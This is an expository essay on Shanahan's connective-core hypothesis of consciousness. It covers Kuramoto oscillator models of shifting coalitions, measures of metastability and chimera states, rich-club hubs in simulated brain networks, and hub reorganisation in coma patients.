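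If they are right, a workspace need not begin as a set of hubs spread across the forebrain. The pigeon's parahippocampal hub could be a remnant of the older arrangement, and the NCL and the movement regions could have become central later. This is speculation, and the pigeon's rich club doesn't particularly support it, because it leaves out the hippocampal formation. Mapping a fish's forebrain would be a better test, since the hippocampal counterpart should be central there if the idea is right.

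### What more should a core have to do?

The remaining option is to add conditions about activity and behaviour. Shanahan's hypothesis already requires coalitions to compete for the core and new combinations of processes to form through it. The worm might meet the requirement for competition, since its club neurons help determine whether it moves forwards or backwards. It is harder to show that the worm forms new combinations, because choosing between two built-in movements doesn't require any.

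Shanahan predicts that disrupting the connective core impairs new combinations of behaviour more than familiar routines. Finding another rich club would not test this prediction, but an experiment on pigeons could, and they would be good subjects. Shanahan's 2012 paper borrows the psychologist Robert Epstein's definition of insight, in which an animal spontaneously connects two kinds of behaviour that it learned separately. Researchers could teach pigeons two such skills, give them a problem that needs both, and temporarily silence either the nidopallium caudolaterale (NCL) or an equally large region outside the core.

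## How do coalitions form and dissolve in oscillator models?

The connections between a coalition's members barely change from one second to the next, so they cannot by themselves explain how the members influence one another for a while, keep rivals out and then separate. Shanahan looked for an explanation in the rhythms of neural activity, especially synchrony, which occurs when the rhythms of different groups of neurons stay in step.

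### Why synchrony might bind a coalition

In 2005 the neuroscientist Pascal Fries proposed that groups of neurons communicate through coherence, a consistent timing relationship between their rhythms. An oscillating group's excitability rises and falls during each cycle, so incoming signals are likely to make its neurons fire if they arrive near the peak but have little effect near the trough.

Much of the research concerns gamma rhythms, which run at roughly 30 to 100 cycles a second. At 40 cycles a second, each cycle lasts 25 milliseconds, so a signal that arrives 12.5 milliseconds after the peak has the least effect. Two groups can influence each other strongly if their signals arrive near the peak, but a third group with equally strong connections can't if its signals arrive at the wrong time.

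Shanahan thought synchrony might underlie both broadcast and competition, since synchronized groups exchange information with each other and exclude groups that are out of sync. Coalitions could also change quickly, because shifting the timing is much faster than growing a new connection.

It is less clear whether real neurons can do this. In *Efficient "Communication through Coherence" Requires Oscillations Structured to Minimize Interference between Signals*, Akam and Kullmann (2012) considered it an open question whether the mechanism could be reliable and selective even in principle. Interference may be hard to minimize at a hub, which receives signals from many processes at once.

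### A model of binocular rivalry

Wildie and Shanahan (2012), in *Establishing communication between neuronal populations through competitive entrainment*, tested the idea in a simulation of 3,200 spiking neurons. Two source groups of 1,000 neurons each represented a different angle, such as the tilt of a line. Both sent signals to a target group of 1,000 more. The remaining 200 neurons were inhibitory and connected only to the target.

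In one version, Wildie and Shanahan left out the inhibitory neurons and controlled the target's rhythm from outside. With no rhythm, the target's activity represented both angles equally. When they gave it a 40 Hz rhythm in time with one source, it represented that source's angle and largely filtered out the other. This worked best when the two sources were half a cycle apart.

In the full version, the target produced its own rhythm. Its neurons excited the inhibitory neurons, were briefly silenced by them, and fired again as the inhibition wore off. The target tended to lock on to whichever source had the more coherent rhythm, so no outside signal was needed to select a source.

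When the sources were equally coherent, the target alternated between them, much as people's perception does in binocular rivalry. Each source dominated for one to two seconds on average, with occasional longer periods, and the length of one period did not predict that of the next. Weakening one source mainly lengthened the periods in which the other dominated, and strengthening both made the switches more frequent. Levelt described both effects in people in 1965.

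Wildie and Shanahan searched for synaptic settings that made the target select one source clearly. The realistic alternation is more impressive because they did not tune the model to produce it. However, the length of the periods also depended on the delay between the target and the inhibitory neurons, so other settings that select equally well could give less realistic timing.

The match is also only weak evidence that the brain uses synchrony, because other models produce rivalry without oscillations. In some, the neurons that represent the dominant image gradually adapt, responding less until the other image takes over. In Wildie and Shanahan's model, random input causes the switches instead, and more of it makes switching faster. *New insights into binocular rivalry from the reconstruction of evolving percepts* describes noise, adaptation and inhibition as potentially important, and the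 search for a full explanation as ongoing.

The model shows how a receiver could exclude one of two competing sources, but not how a coalition forms, because the two sources aren't connected to each other and never cooperate.

### Eight communities of oscillators

*Metastable Chimera States in Community-Structured Oscillator Networks* (Shanahan, 2009; journal publication 2010) studied coalitions with a much simpler model, made up of 256 oscillators. Each oscillator behaves like the hand of a clock, and the angle of the hand is its phase, θ. Left alone, all the hands turn at the same speed.

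The oscillators form eight communities of 32. Each one has links to the 31 others in its community and to 32 oscillators chosen at random from the other seven communities, which makes 63 links in total. The links work in both directions and have a strength of 0.6 within a community and 0.4 between communities. The phase of oscillator *i* changes at the rate

dθᵢ/dt = ω + (1/64) Σⱼ *K*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ − θᵢ − α).

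Here ω is the natural speed, which Shanahan set to 1. The sum adds up the influence of every other oscillator *j* on *i*, and *K*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between *i* and *j*, or 0 if there is none. The influence depends on how far *j* is ahead of *i*, minus a fixed phase lag, α. The model belongs to a family named after the physicist Yoshiki Kuramoto.

With no lag, an oscillator speeds up when its neighbours are slightly ahead and slows down when they are slightly behind, so they tend to fall into step. The lag weakens this tendency. For just two oscillators with a link of strength *K*, leaving out the factor of 1/64, the gap δ between their phases changes at the rate

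dδ/dt = −2*K* cos α sin δ.

The pull towards synchrony is proportional to cos α, so it is strongest when there is no lag and disappears when the lag is π/2, or a quarter of a cycle. With a slightly longer lag, the two oscillators push each other apart. Shanahan described the lag by its distance below π/2, β = π/2 − α. When β is 0.1, the pull is about a tenth of its full strength.

### How to measure shifting coalitions

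To measure the synchrony of a community, Shanahan treated each oscillator's phase as an arrow of length 1 and took the length of the average arrow:

*R* = |⟨e^(iθ)⟩|.

In this formula, i is the square root of −1, and the angle brackets mean an average over the community's 32 oscillators. *R* is 1 if all the arrows point the same way and 0 if they cancel out. Shanahan recorded *R* for each community at regular intervals and calculated three measures from these values.

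The *metastability index* is the variance of a community's synchrony over time, averaged over all communities. It is high when communities move in and out of synchrony. A community that spends equal time at every level of synchrony has a variance of 1/12, or about 0.083, which Shanahan treated as the practical maximum. A community that spends most of its time near the two extremes can have a higher variance.

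The *chimera index* is the variance in synchrony across communities at each moment, averaged over time. It is high when some communities are synchronised and others are not. If four of the eight communities are fully synchronised and four are fully desynchronised, the variance is 2/7. Shanahan set the maximum index at half that, 1/7 or about 0.143, because a metastable system might spend half its time in such a state and the other half with no differences between communities.

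*Coalition entropy* measures the variety of coalitions. A community counts as a member of the current coalition if its synchrony is above a threshold, which Shanahan set at 0.8. With *M* communities there are 2*ᴹ* possible coalitions, including the empty one. If coalition *s* occurs in a proportion *p*(*s*) of the recordings, the entropy is

*H* = −(1/*M*) Σₛ *p*(*s*) log₂ *p*(*s*).

It is 0 if the same coalition is always present and 1 if all possible coalitions occur equally often.

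Suppose there are two communities, recorded at four times. The first has a synchrony of 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3, and the second has 0.3, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9. Each community's average is 0.6, and every value differs from it by 0.3. Shanahan's formula divides by one less than the number of values, so each community's variance over time is 4 × 0.09 / 3 = 0.12. The metastability index is the average of these variances, so it is also 0.12. The variance between the communities is 2 × 0.09 / 1 = 0.18 at every moment, so the chimera index is 0.18. Two of the four possible coalitions occur, each half the time, so the entropy is 1 bit, which is divided by the maximum of 2 bits to give 0.5.

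Changing the pattern shows what each measure responds to.

| Pattern | First community | Second community | Metastability index | Chimera index | Coalition entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking turns | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.5 |
| Fixed | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| Together | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.5 |
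| Unrelated | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 1 |

The last pattern has the highest coalition entropy, even though one community's synchrony can't be used to predict the other's at the same moment. High coalition entropy therefore shows that many combinations of synchronized communities occur, but not that the communities in a combination cooperate.

Coalition entropy also depends only on synchrony within each community. Two communities could both score 0.9 while half a cycle out of step, and still count as a coalition. To detect this, Shanahan used a separate measure that averages the arrows of two communities together. It is high only if both are synchronised internally and in step with each other.

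### A narrow band near a quarter of a cycle

Shanahan ran 500 simulations with random starting phases and random values of β between 0 and π/4. At β = 0 the communities hardly synchronised. Above π/8 (about 0.39), they all tended towards full synchrony. Switching was common only in a narrow band between these values, where the lag was slightly less than a quarter of a cycle. The metastability and chimera indices peaked when β was between 0.05 and 0.15, and coalition entropy peaked between 0.1 and 0.2.

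Shanahan examined one run with β at about 0.1 in detail. Its metastability index was 0.0542, about 65 per cent of the practical maximum, and its chimera index was 0.0525, about 37 per cent of the practical maximum for that index. The coalition entropy was 0.6341, the value it would have if about 34 of the 256 possible coalitions occurred equally often.

For part of this run, three communities had a synchrony above 0.8, three below 0.4, and two in between. Shanahan also tracked which communities were in step with one chosen community. At time 290 it was in a coalition with five others. By time 320, three of those had left and the two previously excluded communities had joined. He used the pairwise measure here, so these were coalitions in the sense that communication through coherence requires.

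The equation contains no randomness, so the alternation must come from the interactions between the oscillators, not from noise as in the rivalry model. This fits Shanahan's suggestion that a coalition's own activity can eventually break it up, though he wrote that the reasons for the alternation were not clear. The two-oscillator equation doesn't explain it either, because with a phase lag just below a quarter of a cycle, the two oscillators slowly synchronize and then stay synchronized.

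Shanahan suggested studying hierarchies of modules like the one in the brain. Caprioglio and Berthouze later reported, in *Emergence of metastability in frustrated oscillatory networks*, that such a hierarchy can by itself produce robust metastability and metastable chimera states.

### What the model leaves out

Shanahan later described the sequence of coalitions in this model as "the dynamical signature of consciousness" under his version of workspace theory. The model shows that a modular network can produce a series of temporary coalitions without anything directing them, but it leaves out several parts of the theory.

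The oscillator network has modules but no connective core. Every oscillator has the same number of links, and the links between communities are spread at random, so no small group of oscillators forms a set of hubs. Coalitions form through direct links between communities, whereas the connective core hypothesis concerns processes that can reach each other only through the core. Researchers have since simulated similar oscillators on maps of the connections in real brains, which do have hubs.

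The model also receives no input and broadcasts no content. An oscillator's phase doesn't represent a piece of wire or a bucket, so no coalition is more relevant to a situation than any other. The model doesn't test the winner-takes-all claim either. Six communities can synchronize with each other while two are left out, but the model has no limited medium for one coalition to take over.

### Delays, pulses and missing links

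A fixed phase lag only crudely represents the time signals take to travel in a brain. In *Metastability and chimera states in modular delay and pulse-coupled oscillator networks*, Wildie and Shanahan (2012) replaced the lag with a time delay. They also built a version in which each oscillator sends a brief pulse once per cycle, which is closer to how a neuron behaves. Both networks again had eight communities of 32 oscillators, but each oscillator had only about eight incoming connections.

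They assumed a rhythm of 40 cycles a second, which makes a quarter of a cycle 6.25 milliseconds. They estimated that fast signals cross a mammal's brain in about one to five milliseconds, so realistic delays could have much the same effect as the phase lags in the earlier model.

In both networks, global synchrony gave way to disorder over a critical range of delays, and the metastability and chimera indices peaked in that range. The metastability index reached 0.024 with delays and 0.031 with pulses, roughly half the value in Shanahan's sample run, and the chimera index reached 0.082 with delays and 0.037 with pulses. The switching therefore doesn't depend on the exact form of the original equation.

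However, both indices could also be high when there were few or no links between communities. Each community then moved in and out of synchrony because of its own internal connections. At any moment some happened to be synchronised and others not, which is enough to produce a high chimera index without any competition.

Wildie and Shanahan therefore measured whether the synchronised communities were also in step with one another. With few links between communities, they mostly were not. They came more closely into step as the share of such links rose, and were completely in step once it reached somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. Coalitions thus needed links between communities to communicate through coherence, which the original indices alone would not have shown.

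To test whether the modules mattered, Wildie and Shanahan shuffled the links while keeping each oscillator's number of connections. Global synchrony fell as the delay grew, much as in the modular network, but they concluded that the more complex switching depends on modules. A weakness of this comparison is that the eight groups are no longer modules after shuffling, so they are likely to have similar levels of synchrony, which alone would lower the chimera index.

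### Are these really chimera states?

In 2002 Kuramoto and Dorjsuren Battogtokh found that a ring of identical oscillators could stay divided, with some in step and others drifting. Panaggio and Abrams (2014) explain in *Chimera states* that researchers had expected identical oscillators either all to synchronise or all to drift. Daniel Abrams and Steven Strogatz named the divided state a chimera, after the mythical beast made of mismatched parts, and defined it as one in which identical oscillators split into a synchronised region and a desynchronised one.

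Shanahan's network fits this definition only loosely. Its communities are often partly synchronised, and which of them are synchronised keeps changing. Panaggio and Abrams say its fluctuations resemble chimera states, and Shanahan often uses the term "chimera-like".

*The changing notion of chimera states, a critical review* (Haugland, 2021) describes how researchers have widened the term "chimera state". A strict definition proposed by Ashwin and Burylko in 2015 requires at least two oscillators to have the same average speed in the very long run, and at least one other to have a different average speed. A state in which all the oscillators take turns being synchronised doesn't qualify. If the communities in Shanahan's network share their turns equally, the network would not meet this definition. In the sample run the turns were not quite equal, because one community had a stronger tendency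 to synchronise than the others.

Other researchers use "alternating chimera" for a system whose two equivalent parts take turns being synchronised, which is closer to what Shanahan found. Haugland suggests that usage may already be so loose that a fairly symmetric system qualifies whenever one part looks more synchronised than another.

The choice of definition matters little to the workspace hypothesis, which requires only that coalitions break up. A permanent division would model a changing stream of thought poorly, and Shanahan points out that prolonged synchrony in the brain is a symptom of seizure. The term "chimera state" could still mislead, because Shanahan presented chimera states as a model of competition in which the winners form an alliance and exclude the rest, and a difference in synchrony doesn't show that one community has kept another out.

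### Integrated information in the same network

Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, including Shanahan, returned to the network in *Integrated Information as a Common Signature of Dynamical and Information-Processing Complexity* (2021), using a measure that does depend on interactions between communities. They ran 1,500 simulations of five million steps each, compared with 1,000 steps in the original study. Metastability was still high in the critical band, so the switching was not just a brief effect of the starting conditions.

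Integrated information comes from Giulio Tononi's theory of consciousness, which treats it as a measure of how conscious a system is. Mediano and colleagues set that claim aside and used integrated information to measure complexity. They recorded only whether each community's synchrony was above 0.8, which gave eight series of ones and zeros. They then calculated how many bits of information the pattern across all eight communities gave about the pattern a fixed time later. They divided the communities into two groups and subtracted the information each group gave about its own future. They repeated this for every possible division and kept the division that lost the least information, after adjusting for unequal groups.

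This subtraction is flawed because it counts shared information twice, once for each group. Suppose the two communities keep taking turns for ever, and we predict two steps ahead. Each community always switches, so its present state gives one bit about its future. The pair together also gives only one bit, because each community is always the opposite of the other. The measured integration is therefore negative, at 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. Mediano and colleagues used a revised measure that adds the shared, or redundant, information back, which raises the score to 0.

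The score is positive only if the whole gives information about its future that the parts do not give about theirs. Two communities that fluctuate independently therefore also score 0, although they could score highly on the earlier indices.

In the simulations, the revised measure was zero when the communities were desynchronised, peaked in the critical band, and fell as they became fully synchronised. It peaked at the same phase lag as coalition entropy, but its peak was much narrower than that of either coalition entropy or metastability. Some parts of the band therefore have varied coalitions but little integration between communities. At the centre of the band, a community's next state depends on more than its own group.

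The result also depends on how far ahead one predicts. Over short intervals, the network was highly predictable, but most of the predictive information was available from its parts separately. Over longer intervals, the network became less predictable, but integrated information rose. Longer-term changes in coalitions therefore depended more on the network as a whole.

This would be difficult to check in a real brain, because a noisy recording could make a highly integrated system look much less integrated. When Mediano and colleagues randomly flipped 5 per cent of the ones and zeros to imitate recording errors, about 70 per cent of the integrated information disappeared, although the peak stayed in the same place.

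Shanahan presents the finding as a link between his model and Tononi's theory. The link is limited, partly because researchers haven't agreed on a single measure of integrated information. *Measuring Integrated Information (2018)* compares several, and Mediano and colleagues revised a 2008 version instead of using the more recent form of the theory. Their measure also peaks in cellular automata, rows of cells that follow simple rules, near the transition from order to chaos. It seems to detect complex activity in general, with or without a workspace. The peak in the oscillator network also can't be due to a core of hubs, because that network has no such core.

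## Does a core of hubs shape the brain's shifting coalitions?

Shanahan's 2010 model produces shifting coalitions but has no hubs. Researchers have since simulated activity on measured maps of the brain's connections, which do have hubs, by placing an oscillator at each region. They can then rewire or remove the hubs and see how the activity changes.

### Activity on a measured map

A whole-brain model has one equation for each region. *Structural determinants of dynamic fluctuations between segregation and integration* uses a version of the Kuramoto model:

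dθᵢ/dt = 2π*f* + *k* Σⱼ *c*ᵢⱼ sin(θⱼ(*t* − τᵢⱼ) − θᵢ(*t*)).

Here θᵢ is the phase of region *i*, and *f* is the natural frequency of every region, 60 cycles a second. The weight *c*ᵢⱼ is the strength of the structural connection between regions *i* and *j*. All the weights are multiplied by *k*, which sets how strongly the regions influence one another overall. The delay τᵢⱼ is the length of the fibres between regions *i* and *j* divided by the signal speed.

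The delays replace the fixed phase lag in Shanahan's model. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 8 milliseconds to travel 80 millimetres, which is almost half a cycle at this frequency. Regions that far apart would tend to push each other out of step, while close neighbours would pull each other into step. The map therefore affects both which regions interact and which can easily synchronise.

To compare the model with a brain, researchers convert the model's fast rhythms into the slow changes in blood oxygen that functional MRI detects. They then calculate the correlation between every pair of regions (2,145 pairs for a map of 66 regions) and compare the results with people's scans. They repeat this for different values of *k* and different signal speeds, and keep the values that match best.

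*Role of local network oscillations in resting-state functional connectivity* (Cabral, Hugues and colleagues, 2011) studied how the slow signals of a resting brain arise. These signals rise and fall less than once every ten seconds, in patterns that seem to depend heavily on anatomy. Shanahan reports that his model, combined with methods Cabral pioneered, predicts functional MRI data well only when the model is in the metastable regime. *Modulations of local synchrony over time lead to resting-state functional connectivity* similarly places the best conditions for resting-state correlations at the edge between no synchrony and partial synchrony.

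This result is less surprising than it sounds, because only intermediate values of *k* can produce a pattern of correlations. When *k* is very low, the regions have little effect on one another and no correlations appear, and when it is very high, every region correlates with every other. A good match therefore rules out the extremes, but it doesn't show that the brain switches between coalitions as the model does. The correlations are also averages over a whole scan, so two models could reproduce them equally well while switching at very different rates. Hagmann and colleagues had already found that the wiring alone predicts much of the pattern.

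Changes over time are a better test. Hellyer, Shanahan and colleagues (2014), in *The Control of Global Brain Dynamics*, measured how closely the signals of different regions moved together, and defined metastability as how much this synchrony varied. They found less metastability when people concentrated on a task than when they rested. *Metastable neural dynamics underlies cognitive performance across multiple behavioural paradigms* reports that tasks raised metastability in several networks, most of all in two that help control attention. Both results can be correct, since synchrony may hold steady across the whole brain while it varies more within particular networks. But they make it hard to treat metastability as a simple measure of how much someone is thinking.

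### Do hubs make more coalitions possible?

Senden, Deco and colleagues (2014), in *Rich club organization supports a diverse set of functional network configurations*, asked whether a rich club increases the number of stable activity patterns a network can have. They used a spin model, in which each region is either active or inactive and its neighbours push it towards one state or the other. As in a Hopfield net, the network settles into a stable pattern, called an attractor.

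A simplified example shows how adding links between regions can reduce the number of attractors, and so of possible coalitions. Suppose eight regions form two groups of four, each fully linked inside, with one link between the groups. Every region repeatedly copies the majority of its neighbours. Each group can then be active or inactive regardless of the other, so there are four attractors. If all eight regions are linked to one another, they all adopt the state that most of them started in, so only two attractors remain, with every region active or every region inactive.

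Senden and colleagues compared networks that had a rich club, in which hubs are densely linked to each other, with scale-free networks, in which a few nodes have very many links but do not necessarily form a club. The rich club produced more attractors than the unequal distribution of links did alone. The hubs also helped regions with few links take part in functional networks. The effect also appeared with human anatomical data.

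A larger set of possible coalitions would suit an animal that has to deal with unfamiliar situations. But an attractor in this model is only a pattern that can sustain itself. It need not be useful, and counting attractors does not show how the brain would move between them. Deco, Senden and Jirsa (2012), in *How anatomy shapes dynamics*, had earlier found multiple attractors in a spin model built on human brain connections, so the basic approach works on a real map.

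### Hubs change more slowly

Gollo, Zalesky and colleagues (2015), in *Dwelling Quietly in the Rich Club*, simulated activity on the macaque map that Harriger and colleagues had analysed. They used the same small model of excitatory and inhibitory neurons for every area, so any difference in the areas' behaviour had to come from their position in the network.

With weak coupling and a delay of 15 milliseconds, each area produced a large peak about eight times a second, with a faster ripple of about 110 cycles a second on top. Each slow cycle contained 14 ripples, and areas whose large peaks fell on the same ripple formed what Gollo and colleagues call a functional cluster. An area could leave its cluster by peaking slightly early or late, so the clusters were temporary, much like coalitions.

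Areas in the rich club changed cluster less often than peripheral areas. The interval between their peaks differed from the network's average by 3.9 milliseconds (roughly 3 per cent of a slow cycle), compared with 6.3 milliseconds (roughly 5 per cent) for peripheral areas. These deviations add up over many cycles. One prefrontal area in the rich club stayed in its clusters almost ten times as long as a peripheral visual area, sometimes for several seconds.

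To find out why, Gollo and colleagues ran the same simulation on six kinds of randomised network. In random networks that kept each area's number of connections, areas differed in regularity about as much as in the real map. They differed least when every area received the same number of connections. Hubs are therefore steady largely because they receive many inputs, and most of that steadiness would remain even if they were no more connected to one another than chance predicts.

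Averaging probably explains much of this. If an area receives *n* independent inputs of equal strength, their average fluctuates 1/√*n* as much as a single input, so with 100 inputs the fluctuation falls to a tenth. Real inputs are not independent, but a hub that receives input from much of the cortex will still tend to follow the overall rhythm. Gollo and colleagues describe such hubs as "slaves" of their own power, because their many connections limit how far their activity can differ from that of other regions.

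The arrangement of connections did have some effect. The random networks that preserved the number of connections were more irregular overall than the real one, perhaps because pairs of areas in them shared fewer inputs. Hubs in the real map also increased synchrony among their neighbours by up to ten times as much as other areas did, partly because hubs often have two-way connections to pairs of areas that aren't directly connected to each other. This arrangement tends to bring the two outer areas into step even when signals take time to arrive. When all three areas are connected in a closed triangle, delays often prevent the three pairs from all being in step at once, so the areas keep shifting. These triangles are more common around peripheral areas.

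The synchrony between a hub's neighbours gives Shanahan's hypothesis some support, because areas with no direct connection synchronised through a hub. The steadiness of the hubs fits the hypothesis less well. If one coalition takes control of the core, the core's activity should follow that coalition and change when another replaces it. A hub that follows the average of the whole network can't do this, because its activity would reveal little about which coalition was in control.

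A defender could reply that a workspace needs a slow core. Someone following a conversation keeps the topic in mind while the sounds change many times a second, so peripheral processes might join and leave a coalition while its members in the core stay the same. Gollo and colleagues similarly suggest that a stable rich club may leave peripheral areas freer to respond to fast-changing perceptions. The reply would be more convincing if a strong stimulus could take over the hubs, but their simulation had no sensory input, so it couldn't test this.

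*The diverse club* draws a different conclusion from the same finding. It proposes that the rich club, whose nodes have many connections, keeps activity stable, while the network's true integrative core is the diverse club, whose nodes have connections spread across many modules. If the proposal is right, researchers who use the rich club to test Shanahan's hypothesis may be simulating the wrong set of hubs.

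### What happens when hubs are removed?

In 2008, Honey and Sporns simulated the effects of damage to the macaque cortex in *Dynamical consequences of lesions in cortical networks*. *Effects of lesions on synchrony and metastability in cortical networks* (2015) applied the idea to metastability, using Kuramoto oscillators with delays, fitted to functional MRI data. The researchers removed regions from the network and measured how the variation in overall synchrony changed.

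According to the summary in *Metastability demystified* (Hancock, Rosas and colleagues, 2024), metastability rose when the simulation lost regions with high eigenvector centrality, a score that is high for regions connected to other high-scoring regions. It also rose when the simulation lost hubs that join separate modules. Intact hubs therefore seem to limit metastability, which agrees with the steadying effect in the macaque model.

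Other kinds of damage have the opposite effect. Hancock and colleagues report lower metastability in people with traumatic brain injury or Alzheimer's disease than in healthy people. In simulations based on the patients' own connections, metastability fell along with clustering. So losing connections does not always raise metastability, and the result for hubs can't simply be a sign of damage.

The difference could, however, arise simply because hubs have more connections than other regions, so removing one weakens the network's overall coupling more. Metastability peaks at an intermediate coupling strength. As coupling weakens, a network that starts above the peak becomes more metastable, while one that starts below it becomes less so. To separate the effect of the hubs' position from this one, researchers need to remove the same total connection strength elsewhere, or adjust *k* after each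 lesion to restore the average coupling.

These simulations find different effects of hubs because they measure different things. Hubs probably increase the number of coalitions a network can form, even though those in the rich club probably change coalition less often than other regions do. The claim that hubs lower metastability is less certain because the result depends on how researchers measure metastability.

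### A measure that can mislead

The usual measure, the variation in overall synchrony, can miss a complete change of coalition. Suppose three of six regions are in step and the other three are spread evenly around the cycle. The arrows of the second three cancel out, so the overall synchrony is 3/6 = 0.5. If the two groups then swap roles, the synchrony is 0.5 again, although the coalition has lost every member. Shanahan's original index would detect the swap if each group were one of its communities, because it measures each community separately.

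The measure can also show variation when there is no coordination. If the phases of *N* regions drift independently, the average of their arrows still has some length, which fluctuates with a standard deviation of about 0.46/√*N* for reasonably large *N*.

| Number of unrelated regions | Average synchrony | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 66 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| 242 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
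| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

A coarser map would therefore seem more metastable than a finer one even if its regions were unrelated. The index in Shanahan's sample run, which is a variance, was 0.054, well above the value of about 0.007 that 32 unrelated oscillators would produce. Comparisons between brain maps with different numbers of regions are more doubtful.

The problem is greatest at the edge between no synchrony and partial synchrony, where the models fit best. *Modulations of local synchrony over time* explains that the number of oscillators has its largest effects at this edge, where resting correlations emerge. Its own model avoids the problem within each region by using equations for an infinite number of oscillators. Realistic correlations still appeared when synchrony varied strongly within and between regions, so small numbers of oscillators alone do not explain the match with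 the brain.

A deeper objection, from Hancock and colleagues, is that variation doesn't distinguish metastability from multistability. A multistable system has several stable states and stays in one until noise knocks it into another. A metastable system, in their stricter sense, passes near saddles, which are states that attract it from some directions and repel it in others, so it leaves without any noise. Both kinds of system produce periods of order followed by change. Large variance is therefore necessary for metastability but not sufficient, and it can also come from random fluctuation.

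By this standard, the attractors in Senden and colleagues' spin model show multistability. Even for Shanahan's 2010 model, which has no noise, Hancock and colleagues know of no formal study that has established whether it contains saddles. They also think nobody has shown conclusively why, or whether, the brain should be metastable rather than multistable.

How long a system stays in each state may help to tell the two apart. If noise causes the switches, the chance of leaving is usually the same at every moment, so short stays are the most common and longer ones become exponentially rarer. Some metastable models instead produce stays that cluster around a typical length. Hancock and colleagues consider this test promising but unproven, and recommend building two otherwise realistic models, one of each kind, to see which matches the recordings better.

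The workspace hypothesis could hold either way, since coalitions would form and break up in both cases. The distinction would matter more for Shanahan's idea that a sequence of thoughts can develop from within, because switches caused by noise alone would give that sequence little direction.

### Hubs during tasks

Most of these models simulate a resting brain, which has no problem for a coalition to solve. *Cortical rich club regions can organize state-dependent functional network formation* (Senden, Reuter and colleagues, 2017) compared rest with a range of tasks. In its model, rich-club regions mostly oscillated during tasks but not at rest. These oscillations could synchronise a set of regions, which allowed them to interact. This resembles a coalition forming through a core more closely than the resting models do.

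Senden, Reuter and colleagues (2017) also estimated how strongly regions influenced one another in each direction. During tasks, the rich club's influence on other regions increased, and interactions among peripheral regions changed greatly from task to task. They suggest that the rich club acts as a gate, letting relevant regions exchange information while it continues to receive signals from the whole network, which resembles broadcast and coupling. But estimates from scans don't show what information the hubs sent, and a general increase in their output would not by itself select one coalition over another.

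Work on controlling networks suggests that hubs might be poorly placed to drive some of the changes Shanahan had in mind. *Controllability of structural brain networks* treats the brain as a system that input to one region can steer from one pattern of activity to another. Input to densely connected regions, many of them in the default mode network, is good for reaching the many patterns that take little effort, while input to weakly connected regions, mostly in networks for cognitive control, is better for reaching difficult ones. If a new combination of skills is a difficult pattern, the input that produces it may have to come from outside the hubs. The hubs could still connect the processes once they were active. A pattern that is hard to reach in a simplified model is also not necessarily new to the animal.

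The hypothesis was meant to explain how processes that have never worked together form a useful coalition through the core, and none of these models shows this happening. The task models reproduce activity from people performing tasks set by an experimenter, and they are judged by how well they match that activity, not by whether they solve a problem. Synchrony between two regions also doesn't guarantee a result that would help an animal.

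A better model would learn two skills in separate modules with no direct connection between them, and then be tested on a problem that needs both. Researchers could run it once with a connective core and once with the hubs' links to one another moved elsewhere, keeping every region's number of connections the same. They would need to judge each version by whether it solved the problem, because Gollo and colleagues' randomised networks show that much of a hub's behaviour can come from its number of connections alone.

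## What happens to hubs when consciousness is lost?

Anaesthesia, sleep and brain injury let researchers compare brains with and without consciousness, a comparison that simulations can't provide. A person under anaesthesia has the same wiring as when they were awake, so their connective core is still there. Shanahan's hypothesis therefore has to predict a change in how the brain uses the core. Activity that reaches the core should no longer spread widely, and processes with no direct connection should no longer influence one another through it.

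A drug might reduce activity throughout the brain, which would reveal little about the core. The evidence would support the hypothesis more strongly if the core's regions lost more influence than other regions, if this happened after injuries as well as under drugs, and if it reversed when the person woke.

### Hubs in coma

In *Hubs of brain functional networks are radically reorganized in comatose patients* (2012), Achard, Delon-Martin and colleagues compared 17 patients in coma with 20 healthy volunteers. Most of the patients had suffered a cardiac and respiratory arrest a few days earlier. Achard and colleagues scanned each person with MRI for 20 minutes, divided the brain into 417 regions and linked the pairs of regions whose slow signals correlated most strongly.

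The patients' networks looked normal on every global measure. The average correlation between regions was about 0.3 in both groups, and efficiency, clustering and modularity were also similar. The patients' networks still had hubs. A study of 17 patients could have missed small differences, but a functional network can evidently be modular and small-world and have hubs in someone who is deeply unconscious.

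However, the patients' hubs were in different regions. To measure this change, Achard and colleagues defined a hub disruption index. They took each region's degree in a patient, subtracted its average degree in the healthy volunteers, and plotted the difference against the healthy average. The index is the slope of the line that best fits these points. Four imaginary regions illustrate how to read it.

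| Degree of each region | A | B | C | D | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy average | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | |
| Patient with the same hubs | 10 | 10 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Patient with hubs in unrelated places | 10 | 30 | 10 | 30 | −1 |
| Patient with hubs and non-hubs reversed | 30 | 30 | 10 | 10 | −2 |

For the patients as a group, the index was about −0.8, so a region with ten more links than average in the volunteers would typically have only two more than average in the patients. An index near −1 means that a region's degree in healthy people barely predicts its degree in coma. A complete reversal would give −2, although Achard and colleagues describe hubs as becoming non-hubs and vice versa.

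The patients' networks did not show the reduced clustering and weaker modules that would be expected if random noise in the scans had scattered the hubs, since noise should make a network more like a random one. The index was negative in all 17 patients. The group result also held for betweenness and the participation coefficient, so it does not rest on degree alone, which can be high just because a region belongs to a large group of regions.

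These changes fit the hypothesis only in part. The precuneus, the region most likely to belong to the human rich club, lost links, as predicted. But visual areas, which are specialists in workspace theory, also lost links. The inferior parietal cortex gained links, although Hagmann and colleagues had placed it in their structural core. The affected regions also varied from patient to patient.

All the patients had been deprived of oxygen or glucose, which may explain some of the change. Hubs tend to use more energy than other regions, so they may fail first. Their failure could then reflect severe injury without causing the coma. The index didn't correlate significantly with the depth of coma, but most patients scored so near the bottom of the scale that the study could hardly have detected a relationship.

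Head movement is less likely to explain the result. Achard and colleagues scanned 25 patients and excluded eight who had moved too much. The rest did not differ significantly from the volunteers in movement. The exclusions left only 17 patients, though, and their outcomes varied widely. Six months later, three had recovered completely, five were in a persistent vegetative state and nine had died.

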